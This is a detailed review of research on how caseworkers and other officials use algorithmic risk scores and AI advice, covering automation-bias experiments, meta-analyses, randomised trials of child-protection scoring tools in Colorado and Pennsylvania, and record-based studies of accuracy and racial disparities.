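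The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a test. For the hiring decisions, they had added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending decisions, they had received money and chosen how much of it to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Professionals tended to favour women when they decided alone, but with the discriminatory system they favoured men and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. With the fair system, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

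Participants did not follow either system very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the general pattern as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following every recommendation. The discriminatory system was also more accurate than the other, at over 91% compared with about 85%, so participants had no financial reason to resist it.

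The participants' own preferences also affected whom they chose, but about equally whether they had a fair system, a discriminatory one or none. Like the Dutch results, this gives no sign that a system makes people act more on their own prejudices. But the professionals did not correct the system's discrimination either. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. Warning officials that a system may discriminate does little if they don't know what they are supposed to do about it.

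### Reliance that builds up over time

All these experiments tested people who were new to the system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments with people who had used a system for a while. Systems that gave direct answers, instead of helping people think a problem through, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

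Spatola's article gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how large the risk it identifies is. A pilot lasting a few weeks could show faster work and few errors while staff were already becoming less able to catch a later fault. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure, which an agency could do with the planted test cases described in the previous section.

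In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers did not generally become more likely to agree with the suggestions over the 45 questions. Those who had agreed with more of the earlier suggestions were slightly more likely to agree with the next one, but this might only mean that some people are more agreeable than others. At a median of 37 seconds per question, the test took about half an hour, which is probably too short for habits to form. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, and Selten and colleagues, suggest that deference could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems. Automation bias is best documented in aviation and healthcare, where people have used dependable automated tools for decades.

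### Competing measures of automation bias

The Dutch studies found no automation bias, while wrong suggestions in Los Angeles did serious damage. These results are compatible because the researchers compared different things.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | The same advice from an algorithm or a person | No extra deference to the algorithm |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Wrong advice or no advice | Accuracy fell by 18 points |
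| Selten and colleagues | Advice that matched or contradicted officers' judgment | Less trust in contradictory advice |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | A discriminatory or a fair system | Participants followed both equally often |

Suppose that 75 of 100 caseworkers would decide a case correctly on their own, but only 25 would do so after receiving the same wrong advice from either an algorithm or a colleague. A researcher who compares the algorithm with the colleague will correctly report no automation bias, while one who compares the algorithm with no advice will correctly report a loss of 50 percentage points.

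The choice of measure should depend on the decision an agency faces. If it is choosing between software and a human consultant, it needs the Dutch comparison. If it wants to know whether its officials will catch a system's errors, it needs to compare both wrong and right advice with no advice. One experiment could answer both questions with five groups, one given no advice and four given right or wrong advice from either software or a consultant.

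The tasks also differed. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that contradicted the score and took no special knowledge to understand. The Los Angeles caseworkers could check the chatbot's suggestion only against their memory of the rules. Official casework can resemble either situation. A screener who has just spoken to a worried teacher has vivid evidence to weigh against a low score, while a clerk checking an unfamiliar type of claim may have no such evidence.

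Neither result holds in every case. The Greek teachers in the earlier marking experiment did worse with a harsh mark when they believed an AI had given it, so the source of advice can matter. Research covered in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* supports the Los Angeles finding. The researchers deliberately used a language model that was usually wrong on their questions. People with access to it were right 9% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it. Financial incentives raised the accuracy of people with access to only 16%.

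### Combined results from many experiments

Before most of these studies appeared, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The researchers converted the 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

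On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for decisions between fixed options, as when officials accept or override a recommendation.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection shows both patterns. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

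The best chatbots in Los Angeles fit this pattern, since caseworkers who used them did better than unaided colleagues but worse than the chatbots. This pattern is also a problem for agencies, because they tend to adopt a system when they expect it to predict better than their staff, and that is when human review most often lowered accuracy in the experiments. However, the results varied enormously, and most of that variation reflected real differences between experiments, so the average doesn't reliably predict what would happen in a particular agency. An agency may also have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge, in which case it is more useful to compare people using the system with people working alone.

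In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results for an update released in October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The update covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 results are still the closer match for risk scores.

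Combinations of people and AI did better in the update when the two handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. By 2024, only three experiments had tested a division of work fixed in advance. Allegheny County's first model divided the work in a similar way, leaving the current allegation to the screener.

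*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that people and AI together do better when the people both learn how their decisions turned out and see explanations of the AI's advice. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An experimenter can give such feedback within seconds, but a child protection agency may wait years to learn an outcome, or never learn it.

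### What constructed cases leave out

Participants in these experiments had one task and few interruptions, whereas hotline staff and police officers often have to decide quickly, with other cases waiting. Spatola argues that such pressure encourages officials to accept a system's output as a matter of routine. If so, experiments without that pressure will underestimate how often officials defer to the system.

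The decisions had no serious consequences either. The Dutch participants dismissed imaginary teachers, and the European professionals earned about €4 to €6 each. Real consequences might make officials check recommendations more carefully, but might also make them follow recommendations more often, because officials are easier to blame for wrongly overriding a system than for following its mistakes. An experiment without consequences cannot show which effect is stronger. The Los Angeles researchers also measured only whether caseworkers answered correctly, not whether more people received the benefits they were entitled to.

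Errors were far more frequent in these experiments than in most working systems. The weakest chatbots in Los Angeles were wrong on 21 of 45 questions, so a caseworker saw a wrong suggestion every minute or two. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the experiments may overstate the share an official would catch. They may also understate it, because an official may have used the system for years and know weak points that a participant couldn't learn in half an hour.

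Constructed cases also remove most of the local knowledge that agencies keep experts for, because the researcher writes down every relevant fact and gives all participants the same description. A real caseworker may remember the family from an earlier visit, know that a particular school reports every bruise, or notice something in a caller's voice. An expert who is valuable mainly for that kind of knowledge will do no better in these experiments than a colleague who lacks it.

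## Randomised trials in working agencies

Researchers have run at least three randomised trials of risk scores in American child protection agencies. In each, staff decided real cases, with access to a score assigned at random. These trials include the local knowledge, interruptions and responsibility of agency work, which experiments with constructed cases leave out.

### A voluntary score in a Colorado county

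*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Hotline staff write down each report of suspected abuse or neglect, and a team of about six social workers discusses it on the next weekday morning. The team hears the allegation read aloud, looks up the family's history and must decide unanimously whether to send an investigator. It sends one for about 30% of reports. Emergencies bypass these meetings, so the trial did not cover them.

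The tool resembled Allegheny's first version. It scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years, without using the current allegation. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, so the score summarised the family's record without adding to it.

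Software assigned each household at random to the intervention or the control group. A team member entered the report's number either way, but the screen showed scores only for intervention families. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group. Workers did not have to consult the tool or act on it. They wrote down a score for 73% of the children in the intervention group, and may have looked at others without noting them. For another 11%, they tried to see the score but the system was temporarily unavailable.

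The analysis covers 4,681 children, and about 170 workers took part in the decisions. The same pool of workers handled both groups on the same mornings, so the results cannot be due to one group having more skilled staff. But if using the score taught workers to assess every family better, the control families would have benefited too, and the comparison would understate the tool's effect.

### Fewer injuries without more investigations

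An agency's own records measure harm poorly because they depend on what the agency chose to investigate. Grimon and Mills therefore linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit, starting 30 days after the report.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children in the control group | Estimated change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
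| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Intentional injury | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |

The 21% fall in injuries amounts to 3.4 fewer admissions per 100 children. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 6.5 fewer admissions, or a reduction of about 2% to 39%. All six estimates are in the same direction, but they are not independent, because one visit can count towards several of them.

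Grimon and Mills put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a single harm index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when workers had access to the score (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures before the trial, but not how they would combine them. Four other ways of combining them gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. The trial is therefore evidence that the score protected children, though a slightly different analysis could have put the p-value above the usual 5% threshold.

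Two checks make the finding more believable. When workers tried to see a score but could not, children fared about the same as those in the control group. The share of children who visited a hospital for any reason also hardly changed, so families were probably not avoiding hospitals.

The clearest improvement was among the children who suffered most. About 1.5% of the control group fell into the worst 1% of the harm index, compared with about 0.6% of the intervention group, a difference of roughly 20 children. Grimon and Mills estimate that preventing the maltreatment of 20 children would save public services at least $1.25 million, while the tool cost about $280,000 over two years. That estimate assumes that each child would otherwise have become a new victim, but many may already have been maltreated.

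The county's records showed no significant change in how many children were reported again or removed from home. The trial was too small to support firm conclusions about removals, since it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change.

Workers with the score did not investigate more families overall or, more surprisingly, more families with high scores. At every score, the investigation rate was roughly the same with or without the tool. One reason is that the current allegation often determines whether workers investigate, and state law requires an investigation of some allegations. Another is that many high-scoring children already had an open case or a recent investigation. The county had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year.

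### How a score can help when nobody follows it

If teams investigated as many families as before, and no more of the high scorers, any benefit from better investigation decisions must have come from choosing different families with similar scores. Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Afterwards, these children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the intervention group, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start, and no investigator had visited these families, so the likeliest explanation is that teams with the score left fewer endangered children without an investigation.

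The results for investigated children fit that explanation. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited in the control group and about 11% in the intervention group. The tool did not show investigators the score, so a high score is unlikely to have made them look harder.

Grimon and Mills propose that the score replaced the tedious work of summarising a long family history, so workers could focus more on the new allegation. They looked for signs of this in the notes teams typed during meetings. With the score, the share of children whose notes mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share whose notes contained words about time rose from 65% to 69%.

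The notes only weakly support the part of the theory about the new allegation. The list of time words includes "new" and "current", but also "past", "prior" and "previous", so use of these words would increase by the same amount whether teams spent longer on the history or turned from it to the latest call.

The pattern of benefits fits the theory better. Grimon and Mills identified complex cases in three ways, and each time almost all of the reduction in harm came from those cases.

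| Sign of a complex case | Share of children | Change in harm index, complex cases | Change in harm index, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Discussion lasts at least 15 minutes | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Recent hospital visit suggesting maltreatment | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

A summary should help most in cases where workers have the most information to weigh. But children in complex cases also suffered more harm in the control group, so any improvement in decisions, whatever its cause, would tend to reduce harm mainly among them.

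The score may not have been necessary. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any score reminded teams to think about the family's past. A trial could test this by giving some teams the score and others a short written summary of the same records. If the summary worked as well, an agency could get the same benefit without a prediction.

### An estimate of what the algorithm would have done alone

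The trial could not test complementarity directly because state law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself. The law requires an investigation when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and would get a low score. It prohibits an investigation when a new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and a high score.

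Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They grouped children in the control group by whether the team investigated them and whether they would have been investigated under this rule. Teams investigated about 30% of children at every score, so only about 9 in every 100 children would have been investigated under both approaches.

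| Per 100 children, approximately | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 9 (outcome known) | 21 (assumed no worse without a visit) |
| Team did not investigate | 21 (hypothetical benefit of a visit) | 49 (outcome known) |

The records contain the relevant outcomes for about 58 of the 100 children. For the 21 whom only the team investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that the children would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. For the 21 whom only the rule would have investigated, they reduced each child's recorded harm by a hypothetical benefit, and repeated the calculation with a range of values for that benefit.

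Even with these favourable assumptions, workers with the score did better than the algorithm alone unless one investigation reduced a child's harm by at least one standard deviation, in which case the two did about equally well. A reduction of that size would be very large, about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. However, the differences in performance could be due to chance, so the algorithm alone may have done as well as the workers did with it.

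The comparison also involved an algorithm built to assist workers rather than to decide alone. Its developers had left out the current allegation because workers would judge it. An agency automating the decision would include the allegation, and that model might do considerably better. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that an algorithm with richer data could in principle outperform the workers. Their estimate therefore supports keeping workers involved when an agency uses this particular tool.

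A second calculation tests whether workers should have followed the highest scores more often. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above average in the intervention group (p = 0.07). A rule like Allegheny's high-risk protocol, which sets the default to "investigate", might therefore have protected some of these children when workers could not see the score, but it would have added much less when they could.

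When workers saw a score of 20 and still decided against an investigation, the child usually came to little more harm than the average child in the county's caseload. This is the trial's most direct evidence about experts' judgment when they disagree with a high score. Some of these children may have been safe because caseworkers were already involved with the family, but that would itself be a good reason not to open another investigation.

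Under the algorithm-only rule, the agency would also have investigated more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families than it did when workers decided. This estimate is firmer than the estimate of harm because it uses only the scores, without guesses about what investigations achieve.

### What changed between versions

Between January 2025 and February 2026, Grimon and Mills lowered their estimate of the fall in injury admissions from 29% to 21%, and of the fall in the harm index from 0.06 to 0.05 standard deviations. The earlier estimates used only the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, whose hospital records covered a longer period. The registered plan had not mentioned that restriction. The later estimates use all 4,681 children, including some whom the researchers could follow for only a few months.

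The evidence on fairness also became weaker. In the earlier analysis, the score reduced differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, with p < 0.01 in a joint test of all four. Grimon and Mills later discovered that a command in their statistical software had mishandled variables that shared a name. In the corrected results, the estimated gaps still shrink by 55% to 82%, but each change could be due to chance (p-values from 0.10 to 0.55).

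The evidence on racial differences in investigations is stronger, but it concerns few children. Without the score, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. The reduction was not statistically significant in the version of the analysis that Grimon and Mills had registered in advance.

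The researchers also withdrew a result from an early draft, which reported that teams with the tool became slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring families than teams without it (p = 0.098), as if experts were reacting against the algorithm. The pattern came from 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool. Without those children, the two groups treated high-scoring families in much the same way.

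### More action for the highest scores in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When the agency had a risk score alongside the usual case records, it placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the study found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

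Fewer referrals are encouraging, but less convincing than fewer injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives in the household that a neighbour or teacher would have reported, so some of the fall may result directly from the extra placements. Those placements may have protected the children, but a count of referrals does not measure any harm done by separating them from their families.

Referrals also depend on who is watching the family, so Grimon and Mills consider repeat reports a noisy measure of children's welfare. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports from the police fell by an estimated 12.5% and those from teachers and other education staff rose by 7.6%, though neither change was significant.

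Supervisors in Northampton shifted help towards the children with the highest scores, while teams in Colorado did not. The Colorado trial was small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate rise in foster-care placements, which may explain some of the difference. But it also found no shift towards high scorers in investigations or other services. Supervisors choosing which cases to examine more closely may also have more room to act on a score than teams deciding whether to open an investigation, who have to follow legal rules about the allegation.

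An agency therefore cannot judge how well staff are using a score from how closely they follow it. A manager in Colorado who checked only whether investigations had moved towards high scores would have concluded that the tool was useless. The expected shift did occur in Northampton, but that alone did not show whether supervisors were examining those cases carefully or deferring to the score.

Extra placements among children with the highest scores can also distort how the model is evaluated and retrained. If a score predicts placement, as Colorado's does, and officials place more children because of it, the prediction will look more accurate whether or not those children needed to leave home. Developers who retrain the model on the new records would then be fitting it partly to the effects of its own scores.

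### A modest effect in Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran an earlier trial in Douglas County, Colorado. They and a fourth researcher later described its effect on decisions as "unexpectedly modest" in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). The tool used 460 pieces of information to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those scoring 20 had a 35% chance.

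The county randomised whether a screening team could see the score during its meeting. A family reported for a second time could therefore be screened by a team with different access, which would make any difference that took months to develop harder to detect. Grimon and Mills randomised households instead to measure effects over a longer period.

Workers may also have given the score little weight. Eiermann and colleagues argue that a tool has limited effect when caseworkers discount scores they find uninformative or disagree with. But a small effect on decisions does not necessarily mean a small effect on children. The trial by Grimon and Mills would have shown no effect if judged only by the overall investigation rate.

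### Information that only the workers had

Grimon and Mills credit part of their result to keeping the current allegation out of the model. Workers knew what the score covered and that judging the new allegation was their job. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly described the score as a summary of history, not a complete measure of future risk. An expert with separate information is more likely to catch a model's errors, as earlier sections explained.

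Allegheny County included the allegation in its second model, but neither county tested its choice. The Colorado trial compared a score without the allegation with no score at all, so it cannot show that leaving the allegation out caused the benefit. To test that, an agency would have to randomly assign families to a score that includes the allegation or one that leaves it out.

Grimon and Mills also think team discussion helped, because colleagues could remind each other to use the tool and could pool what they knew. Most teams had four to six members. The estimated benefit was somewhat larger in bigger teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On some measures, bigger teams with the score did more to reduce harm among disadvantaged groups. Team size was not randomly assigned, so busy days or unusual cases might explain some of that pattern. Every team decided as a group,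 so the trial did not test whether a lone screener would have gained as much from the score.

The county also had workers help design the tool, and their training included examples in which following the score would have been wrong. Managers encouraged them to consult the tool but did not require it. An agency that buys a similar model but skips these steps may not get similar results.

### The developers' part in the research

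The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a university research group led by Rhema Vaithianathan, developed the tools in both Colorado counties, and Vaithianathan also helped to develop Allegheny's. The centre supplied the risk scores for Grimon and Mills's trial and the records of which group each household was in. The trial was part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who have long worked on this kind of model. However, Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, a Princeton University centre funded their project, and their main outcome data came from hospitals. Eiermann and colleagues state that none of them helped to develop the Douglas County tool.

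This arrangement gave the researchers access that outsiders would struggle to get, but it also meant that people involved in running the tool controlled the random assignment. Between November 2020 and March 2021, the implementing partner accidentally overwrote some families' assignments, and Grimon and Mills had to exclude 238 children. The attempted repair moved 80 children from the control group to the intervention group and gave larger groups of siblings without a listed mother a higher chance of intervention.

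Grimon and Mills adjusted for the sibling problem and tested how much the 80 children affected the result. Under an extreme assumption, the one least favourable to the tool, the estimated reduction in the harm index shrank from 0.050 to 0.041 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.101. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the assignments, and the two groups were similar at the start. But when an effect is this close to the threshold of significance, small mistakes can change whether it crosses it. In future trials, an organisation with no stake in the tool should control the random assignment.

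### Randomising the score or the expert

In all three trials, experts decided every case, sometimes with a score and sometimes without one, so the trials measure what a score adds to an expert's judgment. A government that promises a human in the loop is making a different claim, about how expert review contributes to the system's decisions. Testing that claim directly would require comparing cases the system decides alone with cases in which an expert reviews its decisions.

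The Colorado trial still offers indirect evidence for human review. Workers improved their choices without investigating more high-scoring children, so the benefit must have depended on something the workers contributed. Their decisions not to investigate children who scored 20 also turned out reasonably well. The Northampton results are weaker evidence of the experts' contribution, because a rule that automatically sent more help to the highest scorers could have produced a similar pattern.

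The Colorado results also do not apply to every kind of review. Workers there were given a number but no recommended decision, so they had nothing to override. The trials did not test default decisions or compulsory reasons for overrides, which put more pressure on people to agree.

An agency could randomise human review where the law permits automatic decisions and mistakes are easy to reverse. For example, a benefits office could take claims that its system recommends paying, pay a random half automatically and send the rest to reviewers. Auditors who did not know which claims had gone to a reviewer could then check a random sample of each half. The difference in errors would measure the reviewers' effect, which the office could compare with the cost of their time and the delay to claimants.

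## Statistical studies of agency records

Few agencies will ever randomise scores or reviewers, but most keep records of what the system displayed, what staff decided and some of what followed. Researchers using these records need a substitute for random assignment, and have drawn comparisons from a software fault, the years before a tool was introduced, a hypothetical county where staff always follow the tool, and a quirk of scheduling.

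### A fault that displayed wrong scores

After Allegheny County launched its screening tool in August 2016, some database queries returned zeros in place of a family's real history, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. The county eventually found and disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores screeners saw up to December 2017 with corrected scores calculated later.

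Normally nobody can tell which scores were wrong. A child with a high score who comes to no harm may have been lucky, so a supervisor who overrode that score did not necessarily correct a mistake. Because of the fault, the researchers had a corrected score for every case and could check whether screeners treated families differently when the displayed score was wrong. Screeners who deferred completely to the displayed score would have treated all families with the same score alike. No agency could ethically run this test by deliberately showing staff false scores for real children.

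Screeners treated these families differently. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, more than half of those whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff also overrode 43% of the "mandatory" labels that the tool had applied by mistake, compared with 34% of all "mandatory" labels.

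These figures are meaningful because screeners did not ignore the tool. Among cases whose corrected score put them in the mandatory range, the county investigated 58% before the launch and 71% afterwards. Its overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

The study's main limit is that most of the errors were small. A screener who saw a 17 instead of a 19 still saw a high score and would probably have investigated either way, so the decision would match the corrected score even if the screener had followed the displayed one without thinking. Larger errors are a better test, but only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. Among families that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared correctly. This is the study's best evidence of independent judgment, though it must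 rest on few cases.

In 2022, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the fault in a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and found that the characteristics of each case partly predicted the errors. A false zero matters most for a family with a long history, so families whose scores were too low may have differed from others in ways that screeners could see.

They therefore compared cases with the same corrected score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the call worker. Where the tool had displayed too low a score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as where it had displayed the correct one. The odds that the county then provided services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high. Screeners were evidently responding to signs of danger in the call or the files despite the low score. They could do this without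 noticing that the score was wrong.

More worryingly, cases wrongly given a mandatory label had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated as similar cases with no label. Once investigated, these families were less likely than similar ones to receive services. There were only 41 such cases, and the result (p = 0.02) missed the 1% threshold that Fogliato and colleagues had set, so it is only weak evidence that screeners deferred to the labels. It is compatible with the earlier finding that staff overrode wrong labels more often than right ones, because a label can influence screeners even if they can partly tell right labels from wrong ones. Dismissing a labelled case also required a supervisor's approval, which made it easier to agree with the label.

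Fogliato and colleagues describe a similar accident in Maryland's courts, where human errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and discount mistakenly harsh ones. Allegheny's screeners seem to have done the reverse, resisting scores that were too low and possibly accepting labels that were too severe. People may be more likely to correct the kind of error their profession fears more.

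Allegheny's screeners also had advantages that other reviewers may lack. They could open the county's records and see the history the tool had missed, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well. The screen did not display the facts behind the score. If it had, staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and never opened the records.

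### Racial gaps against two baselines

Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied whether Allegheny County's staff made the tool's decisions fairer. They compared the county's actual decisions with what would have happened if it had investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk. In their original analysis, the county would then have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the actual decisions, which staff made using the tool, was 9 points.

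In April 2022, county staff objected to the data, telling the researchers that an identifier could list the same child more than once and recommending a different way of excluding families with open cases. The county then sent new data. Two days later, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported new results. The number of children in the analysis fell from 51,750 to 35,697, but the main finding held. Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

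In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and staff were correct for 46.5%. A change of exclusion rules reversed the order, and the new data gave 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer tell which was more accurate. This reversal is a reason for caution when quoting small differences in accuracy between staff and a tool.

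The racial comparison also has a weakness, because the hypothetical county would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues removed this difference by letting the tool choose the same share of reports as staff had. The tool alone would then have produced a gap of 15 points between reports involving Black children and other reports, compared with 9 points for staff, so the gap is still narrower with staff in charge, but by less than in the original comparison.

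A narrower gap does not by itself show good judgment. A county that followed the tool in 40% of cases and tossed a coin in the other 60% would shrink its gap from 17.9 points to about 7.2, almost exactly what Allegheny's staff achieved. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed scores more readily for one race than for another, and they attribute the narrower gap to other facts screeners considered. Those facts may or may not have been good reasons for the screeners' decisions.

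Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, credit the tool rather than the staff with narrowing racial gaps. They compared reports from before and after August 2016, so their baseline is the decisions Allegheny's staff made without a score. After the tool was introduced, the racial gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, roughly half its earlier size. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, as they disclose in the 2024 version of the study, though the county did not commission the analysis.

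| Study | Baseline | Gap under the baseline (points) | Gap with staff using the tool (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | Tool alone | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Tool alone, same share investigated | 15 | 9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Staff before the tool | 9 | 9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Staff before the tool | 10.9 | 7.6 |

The results for the two baselines are consistent. The tool alone would have produced the widest gap, staff alone a smaller one, and staff with the tool a gap about the same as or smaller than that of staff alone. It is less certain that the tool narrowed the gap at all, because Fogliato and colleagues found no change. Their data end in December 2017, while Rittenhouse and colleagues followed reports until September 2019, and the two teams defined their groups differently.

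Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with the tool alone as "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without supervision. That objection is fair when an agency is deciding whether to adopt a tool, because the real alternative is to rely on its existing staff. But if a government says human review makes its tool fairer, the only way to test that claim is to compare the reviewed decisions with those the tool would make alone.

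In the before-and-after study, the gap narrowed most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the software set the default to "investigate". It shrank there by 6.0 points, or about two-thirds. The county investigated more of these reports than before, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the increase was slightly larger for white children. The default therefore seems to have narrowed the gap mainly by leading the county to investigate white families whom screeners would once have passed over, not by sparing Black families an investigation.

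Racial gaps also varied less between individual screeners after the launch. Among 29 screeners who handled enough reports in both periods, several had shown unusually wide gaps beforehand. However, the 2024 version shows that the gap across all scores fell when the tool was introduced and then widened again over time. Only the reduction among the highest scores clearly lasted.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for signs that greater fairness had made children less safe. They counted reports that screeners closed but that were followed within six months by a child entering foster care. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Investigations that did not lead to foster care became rarer overall, but more common among reports with the highest scores. Some of the families in these investigations may have received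 useful help, while others may have been investigated without benefit.

### Scores in the morning only

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States whose software could display a risk score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. Each team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers considers up to four reports in an hour. The team can close a report, order a formal investigation, or choose a less intrusive "assessment" that requires no official finding.

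The paper does not name the county, but it is evidently not the one in the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills. That trial began in November 2020, 13 months before this county introduced its tool. The trial's records identified 3.6% of children as Black, compared with 17% here.

Haim and Vaithianathan gathered about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report. They report that access to the score led teams to close more low-risk reports and to choose the assessment more often for the ones they kept open. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects came mostly in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned from the tool or learned to disregard it.

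The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of records. The paper's abstract describes comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but the researchers acknowledge that this was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from sorting the earlier meetings into mornings and afternoons. Their main estimates use only 6,845 records.

Without the earlier meetings, we can't tell how much the two sessions already differed. After the launch, morning teams kept 48% of reports open for an investigation or assessment and afternoon teams kept 37% open, although the average scores were the same. This raw difference is in the opposite direction to the reported effect. The sessions also received different kinds of reports. With the fullest set of adjustments, using the tool reduced the share of reports kept open by about 7 percentage points more for low-risk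 reports than for very-low-risk reports, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level.

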